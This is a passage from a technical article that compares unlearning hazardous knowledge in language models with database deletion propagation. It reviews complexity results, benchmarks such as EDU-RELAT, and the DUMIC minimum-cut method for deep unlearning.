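On random data for the smallest witness problem, smoothing constraints cut solving time from over three hours to under 20 seconds. Without them, the relaxed optimum could differ from the true one by more than 30%. These constraints apply only to views in $Q_{pres}$, so they would help a developer only when some conclusions must be preserved.

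The researchers also compared their general method with specialized algorithms on a query that is easy for all three of the problems below.

| Problem | General method compared with specialized algorithm |
|---|---|
| Remove one result with the fewest other losses | About 20 times slower |
| Delete as many facts as possible without losing a result | About 100 times faster |
| Remove at least $k$ results with the fewest deletions | About 1,000 times faster |

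The first specialized algorithm is trivial for this query, because any deletion that removes the target can avoid side effects. The researchers found no public code for the specialized algorithms, so they wrote their own versions from the published descriptions. Better implementations might therefore narrow the other two gaps.

Of the tests, the airline problem is the most similar to removing hazardous knowledge, because it combines a required removal, protected results and losses in a different view. The data covered more than 500,000 flights by 17 airlines in January 2019. It didn't include costs, so the test used random numbers for them. No theorem guarantees a fast solution to this problem, but the solver finished most instances in well under a minute, and the relaxed optimum was often the same as the true one.

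This is encouraging, but each connection needed at most two flights, and the database could list every witness. A hazardous conclusion in a language model may depend on more than two facts, and it may not be possible to list all its witnesses.

If the solver is too slow, the user can stop it early and take the best deletion found so far. The solver also gives a limit on how far this deletion is from the optimum. For example, if the deletion loses 52 results and the solver has proved that every deletion loses at least 50, at most two of the losses are avoidable.

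### What can approximation guarantee?

Rounding the relaxed solution also limits the number of deletions under the source criterion. If a query joins $m$ tables, deleting every fact whose fraction in the relaxed solution is at least $1/m$ removes the target with at most $m$ times the minimum number of deletions. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cat, this method deletes all three facts, though two would be enough. In Makhija and Gatterbauer's tests on the four-table query with a triad, rounding and two other approximations deleted at most about 1.6 times the minimum, well below this limit.

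No such factor is possible for hard queries under the view criterion, so Kimelfeld and colleagues count the answers that survive instead of those lost. The best deletion is the same under both measures, but an approximate solution can score very differently on each.

The query about users and files shows why the number of surviving results is easier to approximate than the number lost. To remove (Ann, calendar), we can close the calendar to all of Ann's groups, which affects only other people's access to the calendar. Or we can remove Ann from every group that can open the calendar, which affects only her access to other files. Suppose these options put 100 other results at risk, and the first would lose 60 of them and the second 40. The second option then keeps 60. The better option always keeps at least half of the results at risk, so it keeps at least half as many results as the best deletion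 does. But if a mixture of the two options would have lost nothing, then 40 losses is not within any constant factor of the minimum.

Kimelfeld and colleagues guarantee a higher share, at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the largest possible number of surviving results. For each of Ann's groups that can open the calendar, we must choose whether to keep her membership or the group's access. Each fact we keep preserves some results, but it adds fewer new ones when other kept facts already preserve many of the same results. A function with diminishing returns like this is called submodular, and known algorithms can reach this share of its maximum when they must choose one option per group.

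The 63% guarantee covers "sunflower" queries that use no table twice. In a sunflower query, any variable that appears in two atoms appears in all of them. Kimelfeld and colleagues also give an algorithm that guarantees only half of the maximum but runs in polynomial time even when the query grows with the data. They show that using a table more than once can make approximation much harder, which is a drawback for multi-step inferences such as the one about grandparents.

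A deletion can also keep a high share of the results and still do far more damage than necessary. Suppose a view has 1,000 results besides the target, and the best deletion loses one of them. A deletion that loses 50 does 50 times the damage but still keeps about 95% as many results as the best one. Adding a million unrelated results to the view would raise that figure to almost 100% without reducing the damage. A developer who uses this measure should therefore count only the conclusions that the removal puts at risk.

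## How far does a language model resemble a database with a view?

The database methods need a list of stored facts and a fixed query, and a language model has neither. To apply the methods to a language model, we have to assume that its facts are separate items, that each is either present or absent, and that a developer can delete one without changing the others. We also have to assume that the rules for combining facts are known and that a deletion never creates new conclusions. Recent experiments cast doubt on all five assumptions.

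### Does a model store facts as separate items?

In a database, a single row supplies a fact to every query that uses it, so deleting the row also removes the results that depend on it. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning has the same effect, using multi-step questions such as "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", which joins a fact about Tesla with a fact about a person. They unlearned single facts with NPO while training on a retain set. Most of the multi-step questions they then asked depended on one unlearned fact.

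| Model | Unlearned facts, % correct before and after | Questions that depend on them, % correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2 → 66.8 | 98.1 → 90.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 89.1 → 36.6 | 81.4 → 88.5 |

Phi's improvement on the multi-step questions probably came from the retain training, since it improved by a similar amount on multi-step questions it was supposed to keep answering. Even so, both models lost many direct answers but kept most of the conclusions that depend on them.

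A model may have learned the answer to a multi-step question directly from its training text. In database terms, that answer is an additional witness containing a single fact, and a deletion can account for it once someone has listed it. Or the unlearning may have suppressed the fact only as an answer to a direct question, so that the model could still use it as a step in a longer inference. This second case has no equivalent in a database, where direct lookups and longer inferences use the same row.

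Facts in small models do seem to have such versions. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented facts and on a sample of two-step combinations. With enough training, the models could combine facts they had never seen together. A fact learned only on its own could be the first step, but a fact could be the second step only if it had already been one in training. The researchers traced this to the order of the layers. The lower layers work out the intermediate answer, such as the name of the CEO, and the upper layers have to use it to find the final answer. When a model learns a single fact, the lower layers already find the final answer, so the upper layers only learn to output it.

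This could change how hard a deletion problem is. The grandparent query is NP-hard because one fact about a parent can serve as either step. If a model stored the two uses separately, and a developer could remove one without the other, they would behave like rows of two different tables, and a minimum cut would find the smallest deletion. But this is an inference from small models that answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can treat each step as a direct question, so the difference between the two uses may disappear.

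### What are the rules for combining facts?

A database administrator can read the query that defines a view, but what people can infer from a language model depends on how they use it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on invented facts about who is married to whom and who was born where, then asked for the birthplace of a person's spouse. The models did well when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once, even though they could recall each fact perfectly.

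The same models could often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. After learning that a fictional Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often immediately name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. Experiments that use only invented facts may therefore underestimate what models can do with ordinary knowledge.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models to combine facts they already had, for example to name the element whose atomic number equals a certain person's age at death. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

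| Model | Two steps, % correct | Three steps, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. Gemini's results are less certain because users cannot turn off its reasoning, and some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected. Its score also depended on the prompt. Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question raised its two-step score from 46% to 60%, although the numbers contained no information about the answer.

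A newer model or a different prompt can make more conclusions available from the same facts, which is like replacing the query with a stronger one. A deletion that worked against the weaker query may then fail. Developers should therefore plan for the strongest query that users could run, including written reasoning and the users' own thinking. As with the rumor query, a deletion that stops the longer inferences also stops the shorter ones, but it may do more damage than necessary.

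### Is a fact either present or absent?

A model gives each possible answer a probability, so a fact can be partly available. The minimum-cut method of Wang and colleagues handles this by setting a confidence threshold. It scores a chain of facts by the model's confidence in the least certain fact in the chain. A removal succeeds if the model's confidence in the target and in every chain that supports it falls to the threshold or below.

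Applying a threshold turns graded confidence back into a yes or no, but chains that each fall below the threshold can together reveal the answer. Suppose ten independent chains each lead to the right answer one time in five and otherwise to scattered wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.25, all ten would count as broken. But a user who tried them all would see the right answer twice on average, and might recognize it because the wrong answers rarely agree.

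It is also unclear which kind of confidence to measure. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a model can express 80% confidence either by giving an answer 80% of the time or by always giving that answer and adding that it is 80% sure. A change to the weights may affect only one of these.

### Can a developer delete one fact alone?

When Choi and colleagues used NPO without retain training, Llama's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep fell from 98.9% to 14.1%. Retain training brought it back to 94.4%.

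In database terms, a developer who tries to delete the set $T$ actually deletes $T \cup E(T)$, where $E(T)$ is a set of other facts the developer did not choose. Deletion propagation can compare choices of $T$, but it does not account for $E(T)$, which depends on the network and the unlearning method. The $T$ it ranks best may therefore have a large $E(T)$.

### What remains when the facts are in a real database?

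Some models come much closer to the assumptions because they keep many of their facts outside the weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built such models, also called limited memory language models. An annotating program extracted 54.6 million facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth, from Wikipedia into a database. The training text included these values, but the model was trained to look them up in the database rather than predict them.

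A developer makes the model unlearn a fact by deleting the fact's entry. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 5% of the TOFU data. The model passed the benchmark's test for forgetting and lost none of its general performance, whereas NPO reduced the performance of an ordinary model.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested what one such model, with 382 million parameters, could still recover after deletion. They deleted facts along with every entry that stated the same fact under other names, and asked about each fact with the database on and off, in 12,228 paired tests. The model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time with the database off, but with it on, the result depended on what else the database contained.

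| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from Wikipedia | About 46% | 0.7% |
| Small, one entry per fact | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Small, with related entries that give the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

For example, after they deleted the fact that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C., another entry still listed the city as the seat of government. A database theorist would call that entry a second witness, which the deletion had missed. The model answered only a third of the questions correctly before the deletion, so the remaining 13.6% is about two-fifths of its original accuracy. However, Raeesi and Roed designed that database to make deletion difficult, and it was tiny compared with the original.

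The weights may contain more facts than the 0.11% suggests, because the audit's settings pushed the model to request a value, and with the database off, the reply was "unknown". Zhao and colleagues also tested a model of this size without its database, on short statements with a missing word. The right word was among its top five predictions for 38.5% of the statements, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model of the same size. Some of these words, such as a person's profession, are easy to guess, but the researchers acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights.

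The design also limits what a developer can delete. The database holds only specific facts about people, places and other named things, while general knowledge stays in the weights on purpose. If a hazardous ability depends on general principles or a procedure, there may be no entry to delete.

### Can a deletion create a new conclusion?

In another of Raeesi and Roed's databases, the entry for the capital of the United States had a neighbor that gave New York City as the country's largest city. After they deleted the entry for the capital, the model answered that the capital was New York City, so the deletion had created a false conclusion.

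This happened because the system looks for the entry most similar to the request. An entry is the most similar only if no better match exists, so the query contains an implicit negation and is not monotone. In the audit, the system returned the closest entry even when it was a poor match. Returning "unknown" in such cases would prevent some of these errors, but a wrong entry could still be similar enough to be returned.

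Without monotonicity, several earlier results no longer hold. A developer cannot safely consider only minimal deletions, because deleting one more fact might bring the target back through a different match. Both ways of counting damage are also incomplete because they count lost results but not new errors, and a confident wrong answer may be worse than no answer for someone with a harmless question.

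### What if users can get the facts elsewhere?

People can combine a model's facts with facts from a textbook, a search engine or their own memory, so these outside facts also belong to the source. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases, Datalog Abduction and View-Updates* (Salimi and Bertossi, 2016) treats protected facts and the rules of inference as a fixed background theory. Outside facts fit this description because a developer cannot delete them.

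Let $M$ be the facts in the model and $X$ the facts available outside it. The developer can delete any $T \subseteq M$, which leaves at least $X$. If the query $Q$ is monotone, then

$$Q(X) \subseteq Q\big((M \setminus T) \cup X\big).$$

If the hazardous conclusion is in $Q(X)$, no deletion from the model can remove it. Even if the model loses every fact, anyone who can still combine the facts in $X$ can reach the conclusion.

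Models can combine facts that a user supplies. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested could not combine two invented facts they had learned separately without written reasoning, but they succeeded when both facts were in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 multi-step questions, along with tables containing all the facts needed for each step. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

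Outside knowledge can also make a removal more damaging without making it impossible. In the example with Ann and Bob, the best way to remove Ann's access to payroll lost one other result. But if the list of which groups can read which files is public, the only deletion that works is to remove Ann from both groups, which loses two other results.

Some outside knowledge is harder to obtain than other outside knowledge. Finding thirty facts scattered across specialist journals takes time and expertise, and a model that supplies them saves both. Knowing which thirty facts matter is also knowledge, and a developer may be able to remove it from a model. A deletion can therefore slow someone down even when the conclusion is still available under the theory. To account for this, the theory would have to include how much effort each outside fact takes to obtain, instead of assuming that all of them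 take no effort.

### What if the danger lies in the skill of combining facts?

Someone may have every fact they need and still depend on the model to combine them. The hazard then comes from how the model combines facts, which corresponds to the query in a database, and deletion propagation treats the query as fixed.

A model can learn to combine facts it already has without gaining any new ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took a small model that had learned certain facts but could not use them as the second step in answering a two-step question. They trained its upper layers further on the same individual facts, presented in the form the model uses for intermediate results, and included no two-step questions. The model then became much better at the combinations it had failed. In database terms, the training enlarged the view without changing the source.

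Removing a skill is likely to do more damage than removing a fact. The general ability to combine facts can lead to a hazardous conclusion, but it also helps people diagnose an engine fault or plan a harmless experiment. A skill that people use only in one hazardous field would be a better candidate for removal. A developer cannot use deletion propagation to find out how widely a skill is shared, because it only compares deletions from the source.

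### Is belief revision a better model?

Belief revision studies how a rational person should change their beliefs. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published its best-known theory, called AGM after their initials. AGM's counterpart to deletion is contraction, which means giving up a belief $p$ while keeping as many other beliefs as is reasonable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one starts with the "remainders", the largest subsets of the beliefs that do not imply $p$. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the person keeps only the beliefs that all of these share.

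If we apply this idea directly to stored facts, the remainders are exactly what the minimal deletions leave behind. The original example with Ann and Bob has four. Two of them lose only one result besides the target, either Ann's access to the notes or Bob's access to payroll. Under deletion propagation, we can pick either. Under AGM, if we consider them equally good, we keep only the facts they share, which avoids an arbitrary choice but loses both results.

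AGM itself applies to sets of beliefs that already include all their logical consequences. It also has a rule called Recovery, which is undesirable for hazardous knowledge. If $K$ is the set of beliefs, $K \div p$ is the set after giving up $p$, and $+$ means adding a belief and everything that follows, then

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p.$$

Under Recovery, giving up a belief and then accepting it again restores everything that was lost. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book was a novel and gives up the belief that she had any children. If a reliable source later tells them that she had a child, they also regain the beliefs about the son and the daughter, because the contracted set still contains statements such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". An unlearned model that worked this way would return the deleted details to anyone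 who supplied the general conclusion.

Hase and colleagues tested how well a language model follows the standards of belief revision. They trained a small model on 100,000 facts about an artificial world in which some facts make others likely. For example, where people studied affects their probable occupation. They then edited single facts and compared the model's answers with those of an ideal reasoner that used the rules of probability. The model gave the edited fact correctly every time, but where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, it was right only 1% of the time. After an edit, it also did not reliably accept the same sentence with the words "is true" added. The researchers note that a larger model might do better.

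Another question is whether a language model is more like an agent, which keeps its own beliefs consistent, or a database, whose owners are responsible for consistency. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, a rational agent would need some view about where the prime minister lives instead, and often no answer is clearly best. Unlearning avoids this difficulty if the model is allowed to say that it doesn't know.

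Belief revision is the better guide when a developer wants to replace a fact and have the model's other answers change to match. The database comparison fits hazardous knowledge better, because the aim is to limit which conclusions a person can reach. The person can do much of the work of combining facts, so they can reach a conclusion even if the model's beliefs are inconsistent.

### Is the comparison still useful?

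The comparison with a database has already produced a working method, the minimum cut of Wang and colleagues. To find the chains of facts that lead to a target, they question the model and decode its inner layers for names missing from its answers. The search takes about 80 seconds per target. The method requires only that weakening the chosen facts makes the target harder to reach, not that the model be a database.

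The comparison can also help a developer avoid a removal that cannot work. If facts available elsewhere are enough to reach the hazardous conclusion, deleting facts from the model will at most make that conclusion harder to reach. Restricting who can use the model's reasoning may then be more effective.

The comparison misleads when a developer treats the calculated minimum cut as a guarantee. The cut breaks only the chains that the search found, and the calculation holds only if unlearning affects no facts other than the chosen ones. Wang and colleagues tested their method on relationships between characters in the Harry Potter novels, which are easy to write as separate facts. A laboratory technique or a method for finding software faults is much harder to divide this way. A calculation that three deletions are enough is therefore only a prediction. The developer still has to test whether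 the model can reach the conclusion after unlearning when it is allowed to reason in writing and given outside facts in the prompt.

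## Can unlearning remove a fact together with the facts that imply it?

Most unlearning tests check whether a model still gives the answer it should have lost. A model may pass such a test and still know other facts that imply the answer, which Wu and colleagues call superficial unlearning. In deep unlearning, the model also loses enough related facts that nobody can deduce the answer from the rest. Deep unlearning is the closest that research on language models has come to deletion propagation.

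### What counts as deep unlearning?

Let $K$ be the facts a model knows and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules for combining them. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, \mathcal{R})$ contains these facts, everything the rules derive from them, everything the rules derive from those results, and so on. An unlearning method that removes the facts in $U$ deeply unlearns the target $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, \mathcal{R}).$$

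This is the condition for a working deletion, with the closure as the query. The closure is monotone because the rules contain no negation. The rules are recursive, meaning one derived fact can help derive another. The target is usually a stored fact too, since the model learned it directly. In that case it is its own witness, so every working deletion must include it.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, the target is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. It follows from two other facts by the rule

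$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

If Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. (The rule ignores stepchildren.) Suppose the model knows four facts about the family:

| Label | Fact |
|---|---|
| $t$ | Camila's child is Wyatt |
| $h$ | Camila's husband is Xavier |
| $w$ | Xavier's wife is Camila |
| $f$ | Wyatt's father is Xavier |

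Suppose also that another rule derives $h$ from $w$. The target then has the witnesses $\{t\}$, $\{h, f\}$ and $\{w, f\}$. With $\{w, f\}$, $w$ first gives $h$, and then $h$ and $f$ together give $t$. The two minimal deletions are $\{t, f\}$, which also removes the identity of Wyatt's father, and $\{t, h, w\}$, which also removes Camila's marriage.

Database theorists write recursive rules in the language Datalog. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) covers the case where the rules only test whether a chain of links leads from one point to another and any link can be deleted. The smallest deletion is then the same size as a minimum cut. The general problem is harder. Salimi and Bertossi show in *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016) that computing the size of the smallest deletion can be as hard as any problem that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve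 by calling an NP solver a logarithmic number of times.

### How do Wu and colleagues score a removal?

Recall measures how much of a minimal deletion a method has removed. If $U$ is the set of facts the model lost and $\mathcal{M}$ contains all the minimal deletions for the target, then

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^* \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that best-matching $U^*$ that the model still knows.

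Suppose a model stores 700 facts, including the four above, and a method removes $t$, $h$ and seven unrelated facts. The method has removed half of $\{t, f\}$ and two-thirds of $\{t, h, w\}$, so its recall is 0.67. Of the 697 facts outside $\{t, h, w\}$, 690 remain, so its accuracy is 0.99. But $w$ and $f$ also remain, and anyone can deduce the target from them. Every working deletion contains a minimal one, so the target is safe from deduction only when recall is exactly 1.

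Finding the best-matching minimal deletion can be NP-hard, so Wu and colleagues use a random sample of minimal deletions:

1. Start a deletion set that contains only the target.
2. Pick a fact in the set and list every way the rules could derive it. Wherever a derivation uses no fact in the set, add one of its premises at random.
3. Repeat this for every fact in the set, including the new ones.
4. Go through the set in random order and restore each fact whose return does not make the target deducible again.

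In the family example, the rules derive $t$ from $h$ and $f$. If the procedure picks $f$, it stops at $\{t, f\}$. If it picks $h$, it must also add $w$, because $w$ implies $h$. Repeating the procedure with different random choices produces a collection of minimal deletions. The collection may lack the best match, so the estimated recall can be too low but not too high.

### Did existing methods pass the test?

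EDU-RELAT, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2024, contains 400 facts about the family relationships of 100 fictitious people and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Its 48 rules connect the family facts. As printed, two of the rules would make a person's son-in-law or daughter-in-law their child, which may be a misprint.

The researchers trained four models on all 700 facts and then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested two methods that start by overtraining a copy of the model on the target. The task vector method subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. The other, called Who's Harry Potter after its first use, leaves the original weights unchanged and lowers the probability of words that the overtrained copy favors. The table gives the average accuracy once recall reached at least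 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both scores for any model. Even in the best result, gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, removing one fact also removed 23% of the others. A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard, since the target can still be deduced at that level.

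The methods had little chance of passing because they trained only on the target. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage. To remove the supporting facts as well, it had to train until the damage spread, which also harmed facts that did not need to be removed, mostly other family facts. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

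These results are old and come from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. The larger ones did better, and Wu and colleagues suggest that they may better capture how facts are connected.

### What if the remaining facts only make the target likely?

Conclusions drawn from family rules are certain, but most everyday inferences are not. For example, someone who plays for a team in Leeds probably lives near Leeds. To include such inferences, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used real facts and replaced the fixed rules with a judge. For each of two models, it took 200 target facts from YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

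For each target fact, the researchers looked for chains of up to three facts that connect its subject to its object. They asked the model whether each candidate fact was true and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A stronger model, o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target from these facts alone. On 50 targets, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

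The forgetting score is the average fraction by which unlearning lowers the rating. If the rating falls from 5 to 2, for example, the score for that target is 0.6. Wei and colleagues calculated the score both for the target fact alone and with the related facts included. Including the related facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most of the 40 runs, and by more than 30% in over half.

In one case, unlearning left a model with very low confidence that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. But the model still retained the facts that the township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County, which make that county a good guess for the township. Forgetting scores fell when supporting facts were counted at lower confidence, so facts that a model only partly retains can help someone recover the removed fact.

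Some of the supporting "facts" were false. One model placed Mooresville in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County in Pineville, and Pineville in Iredell County. A county cannot lie inside one of its own towns, so a database with correct rows would not contain this chain, yet the chain ends at the right answer, that Mooresville is in Iredell County. Human raters gave the target a 4 because of chains like this one, while the judge did not detect them and gave it a 1.

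Forgetting again tended to come with damage to nearby facts. Gradient ascent on all of Llama's weights reached a forgetting score of 0.62 with related facts included, but only 26% of the model's answers about neighboring facts stayed the same. When NPO trained only a small set of added weights, it scored 0.59 and left 94% of those answers unchanged. With the same settings on Qwen, however, it scored 0.004.

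### How does the minimum-cut method work?

Most of these methods did not control which supporting facts the model would lose. Wang and colleagues, several of whom helped create the YAGO test, choose those facts before unlearning begins. Their method, published in September 2026, is called DUMIC, for "Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts".

It starts by prompting the model for facts about the subject of the target fact. It collects the names in the answer and names decoded from the model's inner layers, then queries the model for how each one relates to the subject. It repeats the process from each new name, up to a fixed number of steps. At the last step, it checks only for a link to the target fact's object, which saves many queries.

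A path between the subject and the object may not support the target fact, so a language model judges whether the facts on each path jointly imply it. DUMIC discards the paths that don't support the target, along with facts to which the original model assigns low confidence. It then merges the remaining paths into a network and finds the confidence-weighted minimum cut between the subject and the object. The target and the facts in the cut form the forget set, which a developer can use with any unlearning method.

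Wang and colleagues give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley, who are siblings in the Harry Potter novels. Even if a model loses that fact, it may retain other facts that imply it, such as that Arthur is their father and Molly is their mother. A cut must remove one link on the path through Arthur and another on the path through Molly.

Such a removal can require many more deletions when the rules are recursive. Ron and Ginny have five other siblings. If a sibling's full sibling also counts as a sibling, each of the five provides another path, such as the one from Ron to Fred to Ginny. Together with the two paths through the parents, that makes seven paths that share no facts, so breaking them all takes at least seven deletions. The model must lose the link between each of the other five siblings and either Ron or Ginny, so every possible removal causes collateral damage.

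### How much does the cut forget, and how much does it keep?

Wang and colleagues extracted 4,122 facts from the seven novels and chose, for each of two models, the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. They compared three forget sets. The first contained only the 100 targets. The second also contained every supporting fact the search found, for a total of 616 facts on Qwen3.5-27B and 639 on Gemma4-31B. The third used minimum cuts, which needed only 236 and 232 facts.

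The forgetting score averages over supporting paths. A path scores 1 if the unlearned model answers a question about at least one fact on the path wrongly or with "unknown". Otherwise, its score is the relative drop in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The neighbor score is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same. Each cell below gives the forgetting score, then the neighbor score.

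| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.78 |
| Qwen, SimNPO | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent with retain set | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.78 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain set | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
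| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.55 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.57 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.90 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.42 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent with retain set | 0.11 / 0.98 | 0.21 / 0.94 | 0.49 / 0.95 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain set | 0.39 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

(SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that needs no copy of the original model.)

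On Qwen, deleting the cut caused nearly as much forgetting as deleting every supporting fact and always did less damage to neighboring facts. NPO with a retain set gave the best balance between forgetting and limiting that damage.

On Gemma, the cut often produced much less forgetting than deleting all supporting facts. With gradient ascent, the cut scored 0.69 and deleting all of them scored 1.00. But wrong answers count as forgetting, so a model that answers everything wrongly gets a perfect score, and this model was broken, with neighbor and reasoning scores of zero. SimNPO allows a fairer comparison because the model still worked after losing all the supporting facts. Compared with deleting them all, the cut lowered the forgetting score from 0.81 to 0.69 and raised the neighbor score from 0.79 to 0.91.

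Some of the cut's advantage over deleting only the targets came from having more training examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's target-only forget set to 236 examples, gradient ascent scored 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the smaller set and 0.93 for the cut. Across the five methods, the extra examples accounted for a third to three-quarters of the gain. Unlearning the cut still made the model forget more in every case, but it also did more damage to neighboring facts than unlearning the enlarged target-only set.

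Even when the average score is high, a user may still be able to deduce a target fact. If a target has 32 supporting paths, roughly the average for Qwen, and unlearning breaks 30 of them, the score is 0.94, but a user can still deduce the target from either remaining path. The score may also overstate how much was removed, because it relies on direct questions about single facts. Choi and colleagues found that models could still use unlearned facts in multi-step answers after they could no longer answer many of the direct questions.

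The cut can only break paths that the search finds. The search found at least one valid path for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen. Without names from the inner layers, these figures would have been 76% and 91%. Even where the search found one path, it may have missed others. On Gemma, it kept 1,376 paths, while a search of the facts extracted from the novels kept 2,794. On Qwen, the numbers were closer, at 2,618 and 3,197. This smaller gap may be one reason the cut worked better on Qwen.

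Forgetting also became harder as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. SimNPO's score fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the paths for the added targets. A hazardous field could easily involve more than 200 facts, so this decline matters more to a developer than the good results on 50 targets.

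### Why can a computer find the cut quickly?

Finding the set of facts whose removal breaks every derivation with the least collateral damage is NP-hard in general. DUMIC instead solves an easier problem, which is to break every path in the merged network, including paths that no judge has approved.

Suppose the target is that Ann has worked in York, and a model knows these facts:

| Fact | Confidence |
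|---|---|
| Ann played for the Rovers in 2010 | 0.4 |
| The Rovers were based in York in 2010 | 0.9 |
| Ann coached the Rovers in 2020 | 0.9 |
| The Rovers were based in York in 2020 | 0.4 |

The facts for either year imply the target. Deleting the two facts with confidence 0.4 breaks both derivations, for a total weight of 0.8. But the network still contains a path from Ann to York through her coaching in 2020 and the team's location in 2010. This path doesn't imply the target, because its facts come from different years, but the cut has to break it too. The minimum cut therefore deletes both facts about Ann or both facts about York, for a total weight of 1.3.

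Whether every path counts also separates the easy rumor query from $axb \mid cxd$, which Amarilli and colleagues proved NP-hard. DUMIC sometimes deletes more than necessary, but this lets it use a fast algorithm, and its cut still breaks every derivation the search found.

The other simplification is that DUMIC uses the source criterion, which minimizes the total weight of the deleted facts without considering which conclusions depend on them. Suppose Ann, Ben and ten other people all belong to the same choir and the same chess club. The target is the fact that Ann and Ben have met, which either shared membership implies. The model's confidence is 0.9 in each of Ann's memberships, 0.8 in Ben's place in the choir and 0.7 in his place in the chess club. The minimum cut deletes both of Ben's memberships, for a total weight of 1.5, and nobody can then deduce that Ben has met the other ten. Deleting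 Ann from the choir and Ben from the chess club would have a total weight of 1.6 and preserve all of those conclusions.

Better weights cannot fully solve this problem. Deleting both of Ann's memberships or both of Ben's loses ten conclusions, while either way of deleting one membership from each person loses none. The two damaging deletions together contain the same four facts as the two harmless ones, so both pairs have the same total weight, whatever weight each fact has. No set of weights can therefore match the number of conclusions lost in every case. A minimum cut adds up a separate weight for each deleted fact, but the loss depends on which facts are deleted together.

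Wang and colleagues measure damage only after unlearning. Their neighbor score covers 30 nearby facts per target and excludes every fact in the target's supporting network. If the model forgets that Arthur is Ginny's father, for example, that loss does not lower the score for the target about Ron and Ginny. A developer could compare several small deletions by the conclusions the model would lose with each, and choose the least damaging. That would not guarantee the best deletion, but it would catch cases like the choir and the chess club.

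### What if a derivation is not a path?

Some conclusions depend on several chains of facts at once. Showing that Ann and Bea have the same mother and the same father takes four facts, two about each parent. In a network, these facts form one path through the mother and another through the father. Deleting any one of the four blocks the conclusion, but a cut deletes two because it has to break both paths.

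DUMIC might also miss the derivation entirely, because it judges each path separately and neither path alone shows that the two women share both parents. A strict judge would reject both paths, leaving the network empty. DUMIC would then remove only the target, which anyone could deduce again from the four remaining facts. Reasoning by elimination causes a similar problem. If one of three colleagues baked a cake and two of them were abroad, the third must have baked it, but no chain of facts leads from that person to the cake.

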